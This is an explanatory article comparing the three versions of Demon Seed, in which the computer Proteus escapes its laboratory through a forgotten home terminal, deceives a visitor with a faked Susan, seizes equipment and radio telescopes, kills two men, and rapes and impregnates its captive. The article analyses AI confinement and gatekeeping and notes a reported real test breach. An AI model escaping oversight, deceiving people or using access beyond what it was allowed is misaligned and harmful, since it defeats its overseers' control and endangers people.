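# Demon Seed: Proteus IV in Koontz's 1973 novel, the 1977 film and the 1997 rewrite

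## What is Demon Seed, and how do its three versions differ?

*Demon Seed* is a science fiction horror story about Proteus IV, a research computer that becomes self-aware and forces a pregnancy on a woman so that it can have a human body. It exists in three versions: a 1973 novel by the American writer Dean Koontz, a 1977 film directed by Donald Cammell and starring Julie Christie, and Koontz's complete rewrite of the novel, published in 1997. In each, the woman is named Susan and lives in an automated house, where a computer runs the doors, shutters, cameras and appliances. Proteus takes control of the house from outside, locks her in, watches her, and uses manipulation and physical force to make her carry its child.

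Susan is married to the scientist who built Proteus only in the film, though most short summaries describe her that way. In the 1973 novel she is Susan Abramson, a recluse in a mansion she inherited, and in the 1997 rewrite she is Susan Harris, the scientist's former wife. The versions were already being confused in May 1977, when Richard Geis's magazine *Science Fiction Review* called the 1973 novel a "novelization" of the film that Cammell had made from it. The magazine ran a correction in the next issue, according to Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed*, a collectors' guide to his books. The confusion has continued because copies of the 1973 novel are scarce. *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’* (2025), a long psychoanalytic reading, covers only the film and the 1997 rewrite because its author could not get the 1973 text. One of the few comparisons by someone who knew all three versions is The Bedlam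 Files' *Demon Seed*, a review by a horror fan who much prefers the 1973 novel.

| | 1973 novel | Film (1977) | 1997 rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrator | Susan's side of events, with first-person passages by Proteus | None | Proteus throughout |
| Susan | Susan Abramson, a recluse afraid of men | Susan Harris, child psychologist, the scientist's estranged wife | Susan Harris, virtual-reality designer, the scientist's former wife |
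| Where Proteus runs | An experimental computer outside the house | A corporate research institute | A university laboratory |
| Hands | Pseudopods (flexible metal limbs) | Joshua (a robot arm on a wheelchair) and a folding metal polyhedron | Shenk, a convict under its control |
| Child | A miscarriage, then a male body meant for Proteus | A girl, the image of Susan's dead daughter | A body that Proteus never gets to enter |
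| Ending | Susan damages Proteus and gets free | Proteus goes dark; the child speaks in its voice | Susan pulls the plugs and kills Shenk |

The computer's name also differs between the two books. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, it is Proteus from the start in the 1973 novel, but in the 1997 rewrite its makers call it Adam and it prefers Proteus. Some booksellers therefore call the machine Adam Two in their descriptions.

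### How the 1973 novel came about

Koontz wrote the first version in 1972, when he was in his mid-twenties and already prolific. His first novel, *Star Quest*, came out in 1968, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Koontz, Dean R* counts at least twenty more science fiction novels in the next half-decade. He was also tired of the genre. By his own account, he had picked up a thriller by John D. MacDonald, read thirty-four of MacDonald's books in thirty days, and decided he wanted to write suspense. In a self-portrait from the period, excerpted in Collecting Koontz, he wrote that times had "gotten rough again" and that he was moving into suspense, mystery and gothic fiction while looking for a publisher for "another experimental sf novel" he had just finished.

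Koontz's title for the novel was *House of Night*. In *DEMON SEED From the Author*, Koontz (2010) makes fun of Bantam for changing it. He says the publisher thought *House of Night* sounded like a gothic romance, and the editor, Alan Ravage, thought it sounded like a book about a brothel. In that essay he could not remember where the new title came from. In a Facebook post he said the editor thought *Demon Seed* sounded less risqué.

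Koontz also calls it one of his "last two SF novels", which is a loose description. The encyclopedia's checklist has two other science fiction novels by him in 1973, *The Haunted Earth* and *A Werewolf Among Us*, and three more in 1975, two of them under pseudonyms. He may have written some of these earlier than their publication dates. Still, it is fair to place *Demon Seed* near the end of his years as a science fiction writer, and its subject, a frightened woman in a house with an intruder, belongs as much to the suspense novel he wanted to write as to science fiction.

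Bantam published Demon Seed in June 1973 as a 182-page paperback original, priced at 95 cents. It did not sell especially well. Bantam reprinted it in April 1977 with the same page count and photographs from the film on both covers, and Koontz says the film helped to sell nearly two million copies worldwide in a year. Many readers therefore met the 1973 novel as a film tie-in with Julie Christie on the front cover, though the novel's Susan is rather different from the one Christie plays. The Bedlam Files reports that Koontz later bought back the rights to his early novels to keep them out of print, and allowed this one to return only in rewritten form.

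### A computer at home in 1973

For almost everyone in 1973, a computer was a large, expensive machine that belonged to a university, a company or a government department. Because it cost so much, many people shared it. With time-sharing, the computer switched between users' jobs many times a second, so each user seemed to have it to themselves. They used it through terminals, which were keyboards with a printer or a screen, connected to the computer by cable or telephone line. A terminal did little or no computing of its own and could be in the next room or in another city.

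This is the picture behind Proteus, whose mind stays in one place while its access spreads. Scalar's *Demon Seed (1977)*, a university page on the film, places it in the "mainframe era", a mainframe being a large shared computer. With only a terminal, such a machine could do no more than show text to whoever was sitting there. The story needs something at the other end that can move physical objects on electronic command, and the automated house provides it.

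Koontz says in his essay that several reviewers of the film found the premise ridiculous because computers were gigantic and always would be, so a pioneer of artificial intelligence would never have one in his home. He names none of these reviewers and is making fun of them, so his account is one-sided. The Bedlam Files says the same complaint was made about the novel in 1973, whereas Koontz dates it to the film's release.

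The objection, if critics made it in that form, was weak even then. *Julie Christie bears the Demon Seed* (2026), a blogger's comparison of the film with the 1997 rewrite, points out that the scientist's home computer in the film is primarily a terminal for logging in to work, which did not require a mainframe in the basement. The objection was even weaker as a prediction about size and price. Hobbyists could buy the Altair 8800, a computer in kit form, from 1975, and Apple showed the Apple II to the public in April 1977, the month the film opened. A reader in 1973 had better grounds for doubt, because no home computer on sale that year could have run a mansion, let alone held a conversation with its owner.

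When Koontz wrote the novel, people had seen automated houses in advertisements but hardly anywhere else. Rottinghaus's *The Old is New Again in Tomorrow's Smart Homes* describes how GE, Monsanto and Frigidaire told suburban housewives after the Second World War that machines would soon cook, clean and maintain the home for them. The roboticist Robin Murphy, who runs the site Robotics Through Science Fiction, mentions that Honeywell tried in 1963 to sell a centrally controlled kitchen, for which it would have made every appliance, but the idea did not catch on. X10, a standard proposed in 1975, let devices from different makers signal to one another over the house's power lines, but the lines were electrically noisy and the connections often failed.

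### Earlier houses, computers and pregnancies

Writers and filmmakers had worried about such houses for decades. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in separate underground rooms where a worldwide Machine brings them everything, until it breaks down. In Buster Keaton's comic short film *The Electric House* (1922), Keaton fits a mansion with electrical gadgets, and a rival rewires them so that they attack the household. Ray Bradbury wrote two such stories in 1950. In "There Will Come Soft Rains", a house in California continues its daily routine after a nuclear bomb has killed the family. In "The Veldt", two children grow so attached to their automated nursery, which can reproduce any place they imagine, that they lock their parents inside it with lions.

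The disobedient computer was a more recent fashion. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Demon Seed* places the film's Proteus in a "time-honoured tradition" of machines that refuse instructions, citing *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*, has orders to hide facts from the crew. According to *Manacle Forged Minds*, a 1974 scholarly article, it murders one astronaut, then panics and tries to kill the rest when another threatens to disconnect it. Colossus, an American defence computer, joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes control of both countries' missiles. It also keeps its designer under constant camera surveillance in his quarters, much as Proteus does with Susan. HAL acts out of fear for its survival and Colossus in order to rule, whereas Proteus wants a body and needs a particular kind of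 captive to get one.

That part of the plot most obviously resembles *Rosemary's Baby*, Ira Levin's 1967 novel and Roman Polanski's 1968 film. A young wife's husband and neighbours drug her so that the Devil can rape her, then manage her pregnancy while she slowly works out what they have done. The critic Leo Goldsmith described the film of *Demon Seed* as Kubrick's *2001* combined with *Rosemary's Baby*, plus a dash of Keaton's *Electric House*. The description is a good one, but it does not establish that Koontz had any of those works in mind in 1972.

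In Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Demon Seed*, Murphy sorts fiction about smart houses into four storylines and credits Koontz with starting one of them. In Forster's, dependence on machines makes people weak. In Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains", people clever enough to build such houses are still stupid enough to fight a nuclear war. Philip K. Dick's storyline, in *Ubik*, is commercial, with a flat whose door won't open without payment. In the fourth, which Koontz began in 1973, the house is intelligent enough to be evil and wants to trap you.

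Fictional characters had been trapped in automated houses before 1973. "The Veldt" ends that way, after the children shut the door. In *Danny Dunn and the Automatic House*, a 1965 children's novel by Raymond Abrashkin and Jay Williams, the young heroes explore a professor's House of the Future and are harmlessly trapped because its security settings keep it sealed until the official unveiling. Neither story has a machine that plans to take a prisoner and argues with her about it. If Murphy's claim refers to that combination, it holds up reasonably well, at least against the predecessors named here, though someone may yet find an earlier case in a magazine. She does not claim that Koontz was the first to find smart houses sinister. In Robotics Through Science Fiction's *December 2018* (2018), a notice for her column on the subject, she writes that science fiction had stressed their possible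 harms "from the very beginning".

The plot she outlines, with the creator's former wife as victim and a university computer that works over the internet, is that of the 1997 rewrite, although she dates it to 1973. This barely affects her argument, since the trap is in both novels. Her phrase about an evil house is also wrong, because Susan's house is not evil in any version. The literary critic Valerie Broege, in an essay that Collecting Koontz quotes, describes the house computer of the 1973 novel as a "father-lover", built to make Susan Abramson feel secure, happy and looked after, until Proteus takes it over. In the film and the 1997 rewrite, the house system is Alfred, an obedient electronic butler, and Proteus takes that over too. In this one respect, Keaton's rival, who rewires the gadgets, is a closer ancestor than Bradbury's nursery.

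### Confinement and gatekeepers

The trouble therefore starts in the laboratory, with a machine its makers believed they controlled. Confinement, which writers on AI safety also call boxing, means letting an AI act only through channels its makers have allowed. A gatekeeper is a person who can decide whether to let a confined AI out. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did not think confinement would work, as he explained in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), twenty years after Koontz's first version. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their own house, with a narrow data link to masters who think vastly more slowly than they do. Given enough time, he argued, the prisoner would come up with helpful advice that also happened to set the prisoner free.

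In Cammell's 1977 film, written by Robert Jaffe and Roger O. Hirson, Proteus asks its maker, Alex Harris, when he will let it out of "this box". Alex, who controls whether it gets out, laughs. Proteus then gets out without his permission through the one terminal that nobody remembered to shut off, which is in Alex's own house. In the 1997 rewrite, Proteus asks for release after its escape instead. It narrates the whole story after Susan has cut it off, and much of the narration is a plea to Alex to let it out again.

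## What happens in the 1973 novel, and how does Proteus control Susan?

Koontz set the 1973 novel in 1995. Susan Abramson is a rich, divorced recluse who lives in a mansion she inherited. Proteus, an experimental machine at a nearby university, takes over the simpler computer that runs her house, shuts her in and tells her she is going to have its child. She becomes pregnant twice before she escapes.

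Because copies are scarce, most discussion of the plot relies on second-hand accounts. The fullest is the review in The Bedlam Files, which quotes a few sentences of Koontz's text. Collecting Koontz reproduces a paragraph on the plot from Valerie Broege's essay in the collection *Erotic Universe*. The rest are mostly readers' recollections, some decades old. The accounts agree on the outline but disagree about what Susan is like and how she gets free.

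### The house before Proteus

Susan's father died when she was a child, and around that time an uncle molested her. She grew up afraid of men and coped by withdrawing. TV Tropes describes her as paranoid and nearly agoraphobic. An automated house suits her because it does work that she would otherwise have to let somebody in to do.

The house also influences Susan's feelings, as Broege's name for its computer, "father-lover", suggests. It is meant to give her security and happiness, which any builder of automated houses might promise, but also to produce "reliance" in her. That is a stranger aim, because it means somebody counted the owner's dependence on the machine as a feature. The label "father-lover" fits her history closely, because the computer stands in for the father who died and for the partner she is too frightened to look for. It can't do what her uncle did, at least while it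 has no will of its own.

The accounts differ on how Proteus is related to the house's computer. In The Bedlam Files, Proteus is the house's computer, and it starts behaving erratically at the opening of the novel because it is becoming sentient. Broege describes two machines, with Proteus as an outsider that takes over the house's computer. Her account is more convincing because she gives each machine a separate character and purpose. A reader could easily merge them, though, because Susan perceives only one presence in the house, which one day begins to act strangely.

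On Broege's account, Proteus is a stranger that takes over the house computer, rather than a servant that turns on its owner. It acquires a system already adjusted to managing Susan's feelings, along with her habit of trusting it. A human intruder would have had to earn that trust or do without it. Proteus also uses the locks, which were there to keep men out, to trap Susan inside. Because she has cut herself off from almost everyone, few people are likely to notice.

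### Locks, limbs, messages and hypnosis

Proteus tells Susan early on what it wants. According to The Bedlam Files, she is to be the vessel for a new race of computerised humans. Broege says that Proteus wants a son by Susan so that it can implant its knowledge and personality in a being of flesh and blood. Both accounts may be accurate, since a son who carried Proteus's mind could also be the first of the new race.

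Proteus begins by sealing the doors and windows, which gives it time and keeps other people away from Susan. It needs both because its subtler methods depend on repetition and on nobody contradicting them. One outsider does come to the house, a man TV Tropes describes as an aggressive admirer who has been stalking Susan for weeks and turns up to harass her. Proteus crushes him to death in front of her. The killing removes a man she had good reason to fear, and protecting her from such people was roughly the house's original purpose, but it also shows her what Proteus can do to a human body.

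Proteus kills him with its metal pseudopods. Biologists use the word, which means "false feet", for the temporary arms that an amoeba pushes out to move and feed. It suits a machine named after a Greek sea god who changed shape to avoid capture. Broege mentions that the metal is an amorphous alloy, which is a real kind of metal whose atoms lie in no regular pattern. Researchers in California made the first one in 1960 by cooling molten gold and silicon extremely fast. Real amorphous alloys are strong and springy, but they don't extend and move on command, so Koontz was giving an up-to-date name to an imaginary substance.

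Proteus uses its pseudopods to carry out invasive tests on Susan's body and then to rape and impregnate her. If it controlled only doors and cameras, it could hold her prisoner and talk to her, but could not make her pregnant. Everything else it does makes this physical force easier to apply or harder to resist.

Subliminal messages belong to that second group. They are words or images presented too briefly or faintly for a person to notice, but meant to influence her anyway. The idea became famous in 1957, when the American market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing instructions on the screen for a fraction of a second. He later admitted that he had collected too little data to show anything, though many people went on believing him. In the novel the messages work, wearing down Susan's resistance without giving her anything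 to argue with. Koontz based a thriller on the idea three years later, *Night Chills*, in which a scientist uses subliminal conditioning and a chemical in the water supply to gain control of a town.

Proteus extends its control through hypnotic suggestion, making Susan undress and perform sexually for it each night. Real hypnotists cannot command people this way, though novelists have exaggerated the powers of hypnosis since the nineteenth century. When Proteus uses its pseudopods to force Susan, her refusal stays visible to her and to the reader, but under hypnosis she behaves as if she had agreed. Any such agreement is coerced consent, meaning agreement obtained by threats, captivity or manipulation, and her behaviour under hypnosis is no evidence of what she wants.

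### What each narrator can hide

The novel alternates between Susan's side of events and Proteus's first-person passages, and readers have disagreed about how well this works. *Demon Seed by Dean Koontz* (2016), a short review of a 1977 paperback on the blog Reading by Pub Light, mentions the multiple points of view while recommending the novel as "focused and entertaining". The Bedlam Files finds Proteus's passages the most annoying thing in the novel.

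Susan's chapters can mislead because she cannot notice a subliminal message and may take a hypnotic suggestion for her own wish. If she seems calm or willing, the reader cannot be sure how much of that is her own. Proteus knows what it has done to her, but it has a great deal to excuse. *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’* calls the Proteus of the 1997 rewrite an unreliable narrator because it describes itself as truthful and opposed to violence when the events show that it is neither. Readers can reasonably suspect the 1973 Proteus of the same thing, but they can compare its claims with Susan's chapters, which is not possible in the rewrite.

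The Bedlam Files suggests, less flatteringly, that Koontz needed the first-person passages to justify a ridiculous plot. At one point Proteus delivers what the review calls a scholarly dissertation on why a computer would behave in such an un-computer-like way. Koontz may well have written it for that reason, but it can also work as characterisation, because a captor who lectures at length to justify his conduct is quite believable.

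The alternation matters most when Proteus reports that Susan had several orgasms while it was raping her. Broege's summary presents this as a plot event. The Bedlam Files, quoting Proteus, concludes that the process "isn't entirely unpleasant for either party". But Proteus is her rapist, has fallen in love with her and would like to think that she enjoyed it. Broege adds that Susan never returns this love.

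Even if the claim is true within the story, it does not amount to consent. Real victims' bodies can respond sexually during an assault, and attackers have used this to persuade them that they were willing. Read this way, the passage is a fairly accurate picture of how an abuser describes what he has done.

Koontz probably did not intend it that way. Goodreads' *Security*, the page for a German translation, gathers reviews of the novel's various editions, and one reviewer quotes a later afterword in which Koontz says that the first version "contained no humor". So the 1973 reader gets no comic exaggeration to signal that Proteus is a fool about women. Koontz had also been writing pornography, which he said in his self-portrait of the period he could no longer stand, and The Bedlam Files says the sexual passages in this novel recall those books. The scene probably exposes a rapist's excuses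 while also offering readers the excitement of believing them, and the second effect looks more deliberate than the first.

### Two pregnancies

Susan first becomes pregnant about halfway through the novel. Early in the pregnancy she dreams that "her belly split open, like an eggshell" and that a dark, formless thing uses her body as a handhold to climb out. The dream is the best evidence against Proteus's account of her feelings, because it comes from her side of the story and shows that hypnosis and soothing have not removed her terror.

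The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups *Demon Seed* with Koontz's 1970 novel *Beastchild* as stories of monstrous children, whom it describes as embodying a horror at what may be alien under the human skin. That reading fits the dream well enough, but Susan also has a more ordinary reason to be afraid. Proteus has forced a pregnancy on her and she has no way of ending it, which is reproductive coercion whether or not the child is monstrous.

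The pregnancy ends in a miscarriage. Proteus, which has become more attached to Susan in the meantime, impregnates her again, this time so that the child will give it a male body in which it can have sex with her. Someone might defend the original aim of creating a new kind of human being as a benefit to others, though not the way Proteus pursues it, but the new plan benefits only Proteus.

TV Tropes notes that the 1973 Proteus gradually grows more abusive, while the 1997 version is openly violent and hateful. A Spanish-speaking reviewer on Goodreads found the novel's opening promising and original, but thought the plot then changed direction too hurriedly and dwelt on the machine's fantasies until it became monotonous and hard to stomach. Another Goodreads reader, who first read the novel at high school in the early 1980s, remembers it as more claustrophobic than the rewrite, which hurries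 through most of the pregnancy. Both may be describing the same quality, since months in a sealed house with one obsessive companion would be monotonous, and a novelist who conveys that faithfully risks boring readers.

During her captivity, Susan tries to kill herself. The attempt fails, but it threatens Proteus more directly than an argument could, because her life is the one thing she can withhold. Proteus has shown that it can replace a lost pregnancy, but it needs Susan alive to carry another. Such a desperate act of resistance makes it harder to believe that she has accepted her situation, whatever she may do under hypnosis.

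### Hasty writing, or hypnosis and abuse?

Susan does not always resist. The Bedlam Files complains that she is "assertive and submissive by turns", according to what the plot needs, and blames the speed at which Koontz was working. The review counts six Koontz novels in 1973 and ten the year before. In *Demon Seed from a Koontz Perspective*, Koontz says that when he reread the 1973 text, he decided it was more a clever idea than a novel.

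Susan's swings between compliance and rebellion have a cause within the story. A woman under hypnosis and subliminal influence ought to comply while they hold and rebel when they weaken, and the changes would look arbitrary to an observer. Her childhood may also help explain them. A child abused by a relative usually can't leave, and may learn that going along is safer than fighting. When someone traps her again as an adult, she may fall back on this, then be disgusted with herself and fight. Readers in June 1973 did not yet have the term "Stockholm syndrome" for a captive who seems to side with her captor. It comes from a bank robbery that August, and many psychologists dispute it as a diagnosis.

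The events just before each of Susan's swings would show whether Koontz planned them. He did if she submits after a session of hypnosis and rebels when one fails. The Bedlam Files claims instead that she turns meek or bold whenever a scene requires it, but gives no example. Other readers don't remember swings. TV Tropes describes Susan as starting out timid and growing into a stronger-willed woman who openly defies Proteus. The Goodreads reader from the 1980s recalls someone "a lot more passive" than the Susan of the rewrite, and thinks feminists would be right to complain about her. These descriptions can't all be accurate, but it isn't surprising that readers' impressions of Susan differ when Proteus repeatedly overrides her will.

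Hypnosis is also convenient for a writer in a hurry, because it excuses almost any change of behaviour without preparation. The two explanations are probably both true: Koontz wrote quickly, and he had picked a device that hides the gaps. The swings in behaviour are weak evidence of carelessness by themselves. The ending and the prose are better evidence. Even The Bedlam Files, which likes this version best, calls the prose wobbly in places.

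### How Susan gets free, and the moral about "the machine"

Near the end Susan comes face to face with the child. The Goodreads reader remembers a more physical struggle with "the monster" than the one in the rewrite, although he also remembers Susan as passive. She also gets free of Proteus, but the two main accounts differ on how. Broege says that she damages it badly enough to free herself. The Bedlam Files describes a tacked-on happy ending with "an altogether implausible last-minute rescue". Perhaps help arrives after she has done the damage, or perhaps the reviewer uses "rescue" loosely for a lucky escape.

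Who saves Susan affects what kind of story this is. If other people save her, she ends up safe but still dependent on protection, much as before. If she saves herself, a woman who dealt with her uncle's abuse by hiding has finally fought something that abused her. The second outcome would be typical of Koontz. EBSCO's *Dean R. Koontz*, a reference article, says that one of his goals has been to show that people can overcome the disabilities their pasts impose on them, as he had to after a frightening childhood, and that he does not regard himself as a horror writer because his novels are too optimistic. The happy ending may be clumsy, but it is less of an afterthought than "tacked-on" suggests.

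The novel then turns to humanity in general. While people were busy with petty differences of race and philosophy, Koontz writes, "men had ignored the much larger threat which had grown behind them. The machine." The Bedlam Files finds this preachy, like his later work. In the Spanish translation, quoted by the other Goodreads reviewer, the threat takes shape on the horizon instead of behind people, and it comes from "las Máquinas", the machines in the plural. Koontz's English is closer to what happens to Susan, because she was watching for men outside when the danger came through the computer in her own house.

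The moral does not fit the plot very well. The house computer was a machine too, and it did Susan no harm until Proteus took it over. Her uncle was the first person to hurt her, and the man Proteus kills had been stalking her for weeks. Proteus watches her undress, forces itself on her, says it loves her and reports that she enjoyed it. She would have had the same reasons to fear a man who did those things.

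## How does Proteus get out of the laboratory in the film, and how plausible is it?

Proteus reaches Alex Harris's house about twenty-five minutes into the film, through the forgotten terminal in his basement. Most of what makes the escape possible has happened by then. Proteus controls the house for at least four weeks before anyone at the laboratory works out where it has gone.

### What the sponsors see

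Alex runs the Proteus project at the Institute for Data Analysis, a secret research centre built into a mountainside and owned by a corporation called ICON. After eight years of work, his team installs the last module, and he dictates a note predicting that Proteus will make many functions of the human brain obsolete. A few days later, a group of executives comes to see what ICON has paid for.

Alex tells them that Proteus is organic inside, a mesh of synthetic RNA molecules that grow and form their own connections as it learns. Cells use RNA to carry and act on genetic instructions, but nobody has made a brain out of it. *A chilling prescient and deceptively complex sci-fi thriller of a film* (2021), a long recap by Sci Fi Film Fiesta, quotes him also calling Proteus "self-programming" and "goal-oriented". Yet he describes its job much more modestly, as answering people's questions. These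 two descriptions don't fit together well. A machine that rewrites its own program in pursuit of goals may end up with goals that nobody gave it, and Alex seems to have no plan for that beyond an off switch.

He then shows them that in ninety-one hours, by theory alone, Proteus has worked out a treatment for leukemia, the disease that killed Alex and Susan's daughter. Alex boasts that it performed no experiments, although McKenzie, in *Enter the Blue Void*, says that it worked from apes in which the laboratory had induced the disease. One executive asks whether anybody has patented the treatment. A scene-by-scene recap on the fan site Triskaidekafiles praises the way Alex waves this question aside, because it shows how little he cares about the business he works for. Alex and the executives take the treatment as proof that the machine works. It also shows that Proteus can do a great deal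 with information alone, which should worry anyone relying on its lack of hands to contain it.

The visitors also want to hear it speak. In the Dialogue Room, a carpeted lounge with sofas, the linguist Soong Yen has been reading Proteus a history of China's first emperor, who burned books so that history would begin with him. Alex asks Proteus what it thinks of this. Proteus answers, and the staff then see it go beyond the question and start theorising without being asked. Soong Yen becomes agitated and ends the conversation by shutting it off.

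### Proteus asks for a terminal

The next day a newspaper prints a short speculative article about Proteus. Alex guesses that ICON is letting financial and military interests know what it has. He reassures his colleagues that ICON has guaranteed them at least 20 per cent of the machine's time for pure research, which leaves up to 80 per cent for paying work. A retrospective by the review site Frame Rated lists mining companies, financial corporations and the military among the backers. Right after reassuring his colleagues, Alex gets a message that Proteus wants to talk to him.

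Someone has asked Proteus for a program to extract ores and minerals from the ocean floor, and it wants to know what the metal is for. Alex replies that customers don't have to give reasons, and that he built Proteus to answer questions rather than ask them. Proteus says that reason is the one emotion Alex has permitted it, and that its mind was not designed for mindless labour. It then asks for private use of a terminal so that it can study man, "his isometric body and his glass-jaw mind". The last phrase is an insult, since a boxer with a glass jaw is easily knocked out.

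Alex says that no terminals are free. Proteus asks when Alex will let it "out of this box". Alex laughs, and Proteus plays his laughing face back to him on a video screen. *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’* interprets this as a son mocking his father. Alex switches off and leaves.

Alex has been a good gatekeeper, more or less by accident. Unlike Vernor Vinge's imagined prisoner, Proteus can't win its freedom by being helpful. It has just produced a leukemia treatment, and Alex still won't lend it a terminal. But he says none is available without checking, and a check might have reminded him of the one in his own basement.

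Alex also trusts the switch too much. In a plot summary that Wikipedia carried in 2008, he shuts the computer down and it restarts itself after he leaves. Sci Fi Film Fiesta says that he cuts only the communications link. On either account, he can stop Proteus from talking to him but wrongly assumes that he has stopped it altogether.

### The terminal in the basement

Summaries of the film disagree about the state of the home terminal. The 2008 Wikipedia summary says that Alex, before moving out, phoned his colleague Walter Gabler and asked him to shut it down. Popshifter's *There Is No Alfred, Only Proteus* (2011) says he asked his assistant to put it into maintenance mode. Kelly Parks's 2002 review for the horror site Feo Amante says he planned to have the equipment taken away. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the staff shut down all Proteus's other terminals but overlooked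 this one.

Paul Sherman's DVD review for Turner Classic Movies gives the explanation that makes the best sense of the plot. The terminal was shut down but still connected to Proteus's mainframe, so Proteus could turn it on remotely. If so, Gabler may have done exactly what Alex asked. The mistake was to assume that turning the terminal off disconnected it, when only cutting the line or removing the terminal would have done that. Alex had made the same mistake in the Dialogue Room.

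The overlooked terminal is the most believable part of the escape. Organisations often lose track of equipment, particularly when a senior person keeps it at home. Alex was in the middle of a separation when he gave the instruction, so he had good reason to want the terminal dealt with but also to avoid going back downstairs to check.

Proteus's escape resembles a real case in one respect. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of which dated back to April. In both cases, people were wrong about what an AI could reach. But the Claude models were taking a cybersecurity test set by their makers, whereas Proteus asks for access,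 is refused and looks for another way to carry out its own plan.

Proteus's brain never leaves the laboratory, although Scalar describes its consciousness as travelling through the network and McKenzie calls it a program that can occupy various terminals. When the staff eventually shut the brain down, the voice in the house stops too. Proteus is therefore as easy to kill as before, which helps explain why it is in a hurry to have a child.

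### Joshua and the polyhedron

Alfred, the house computer, is upstairs from the terminal. Before leaving for a planned three-month separation, Alex loads it with a giant floppy disk holding its instructions for that period. Someone in the film calls the house more secure than Fort Knox, and it has steel shutters and cameras that follow people around. Alfred controls all of this equipment and cannot detect that its commands now come from Proteus.

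The takeover sets off an alarm that wakes Susan that night. Proteus silences it, and Alfred's voice assures her that the house is secure. In the morning she finds cream in her coffee, which she doesn't take and Alfred is programmed to leave out. She phones Gabler, who tells her that the house system is a preprogrammed gadget that "doesn't decide things", which was true until Proteus took control of it.

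When Susan tries to go out, Proteus keeps the doors locked, closes the shutters and blocks her telephone calls. She tries to cut the power, but fails. When she tries to open a door, an electric shock knocks her out, and Proteus then needs something that can pick her up.

Proteus acts through Joshua, Alex's wheelchair-mounted robot arm, which ends in a human-looking hand. Joshua carries Susan to the basement, where Proteus restrains and examines her. Triskaidekafiles is impressed that a machine like this can tie knots, which are hard for robots because rope changes shape as they handle it. David Pynadath (2008), an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, picks out Joshua in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, in a comic review of the film addressed to ambitious evil computers. He points out that "assistive technology" gives such a computer a good way to act on the world and a wholesome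 cover story. The joke has a serious point, since a robot strong and careful enough to lift a disabled person can also lift a prisoner.

Joshua is slow and has only one arm, so Proteus uses the basement workshop to build a large polyhedron from hinged metal triangles. It can unfold, roll, reach and close around things. Popshifter compares it to a Rubik's Snake, the toy made of wedges that twist into different shapes. The Dissolve's *Part Eight*, an essay on computers in 1970s science fiction films, finds its clumsiness effective because the polyhedron looks like something new struggling to come into the world.

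As engineering, the polyhedron is by far the least plausible part of the escape. Popshifter says that Proteus makes it with smelting equipment already in the basement, while Parks describes a device that fabricates objects, rather like one in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. Either would have been very unusual in a home in 1977. The polyhedron has no obvious motors or power supply, yet it later bursts up through the kitchen floor. Frame Rated admires it but admits that it defies gravity.

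Still, the order in which Proteus takes control of the house is quite well thought out. It uses the terminal to take over Alfred, uses Alfred to control the doors, the cameras and Joshua, and uses the workshop to build things Alex hadn't left there. Alex might have judged each device harmless by itself, but he doesn't seem to have considered what someone could do with all of them at once. It probably never occurred to him that anyone else could try.

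The film also, understandably, doesn't explain how the line to the house could carry enough data. A typical telephone modem for a terminal in 1977 carried about thirty characters of text a second. Proteus would need many thousands of times that to watch the cameras, let alone send moving pictures back. ICON may have laid a special cable to the house of its most important scientist, but that would make it even odder that nobody remembered it.

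### Walter Gabler's two visits

Gabler is the only person at the institute who notices that anything is wrong. Susan had asked him to look at the house system, so he comes to the door. She is a prisoner in the basement, so Proteus impersonates her on the monitor with a synthetic picture and voice and tells him that everything is fine. Gabler finds her manner strange but accepts that he can't do much if she says she is all right, and he leaves.

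Frame Rated compares the false Susan to deepfakes, computer-made pictures or recordings that pass for a real person. This was fantasy in 1977, and of everything Proteus does in the film, it has aged best. Gabler's mistake is also easy to understand. He thought he was checking on Susan, but the doorbell, screen and loudspeaker all belonged to the system he had come to inspect. He could have ruled out a fake by insisting she come to the door.

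Gabler comes back later, still uneasy, and this time Proteus lets him in. Proteus can't fake Susan in person, so it orders her to get rid of him herself. She behaves so oddly that he says he will fetch Alex. Proteus then drops the pretence and sends in Joshua, now armed with a laser. The laser appears to be Alex's own workshop equipment, since McKenzie notes that its blue beams are the same ones Alex used earlier to shape a pair of spectacle lenses. Gabler uses a mirror to turn the beam back on a camera and destroys its lens. Parks, who has reservations about the film's science, praises this as a rare scene that shows how a person would really fight a laser. Gabler then goes down to the basement, where the polyhedron closes around him, crushes him and cuts off his head.

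By this stage Proteus has tried asking, deception and force. Asking has got it nothing. Deception has gained it time, first with the cancelled alarm and Alfred's reassurance, then with the false Susan, but the second deception only works until Gabler thinks it over. All its physical power comes from equipment that Alex left connected, or from things it made with that equipment, so a technician could have prevented everything by cutting the connection beforehand. A stricter gatekeeper would not have changed the outcome, and a more suspicious visitor would have changed it only if he had brought help.

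Proteus is also very lucky. Gabler, who works with Alex, dies before the twenty-eight-day pregnancy begins, and in Triskaidekafiles' recap, nobody goes looking for him.

### How the laboratory finds out

The staff have more than one warning that they have lost control of Proteus. It asks for a terminal and demands to be let out, and later it refuses to work on the mining program. The refusal alarms the institute, but the staff are finally led to shut Proteus down when somebody there notices that it has taken over a group of radio telescopes and pointed them towards Orion. Proteus has been using them to show Susan images of distant galaxies.

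The staff's reaction is more reasonable than it looks, though Triskaidekafiles finds it hilarious because Proteus had already disobeyed them to their faces. When Proteus refused an order, they could still argue with it or wait. By moving a telescope it was never given access to, it shows them that it can act outside the limits they thought they had set. They quickly start to imagine what else it might reach, including satellites and nuclear weapons.

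Alex can't see how Proteus is doing this without a terminal of its own. Then his superior mentions that people had worried about security because Alex had one at home, and Alex understands and races to the house. People at ICON had recognized the risk, then, but either didn't press the matter or accepted an assurance that Alex had dealt with it, which is depressing and one of the film's more realistic details.

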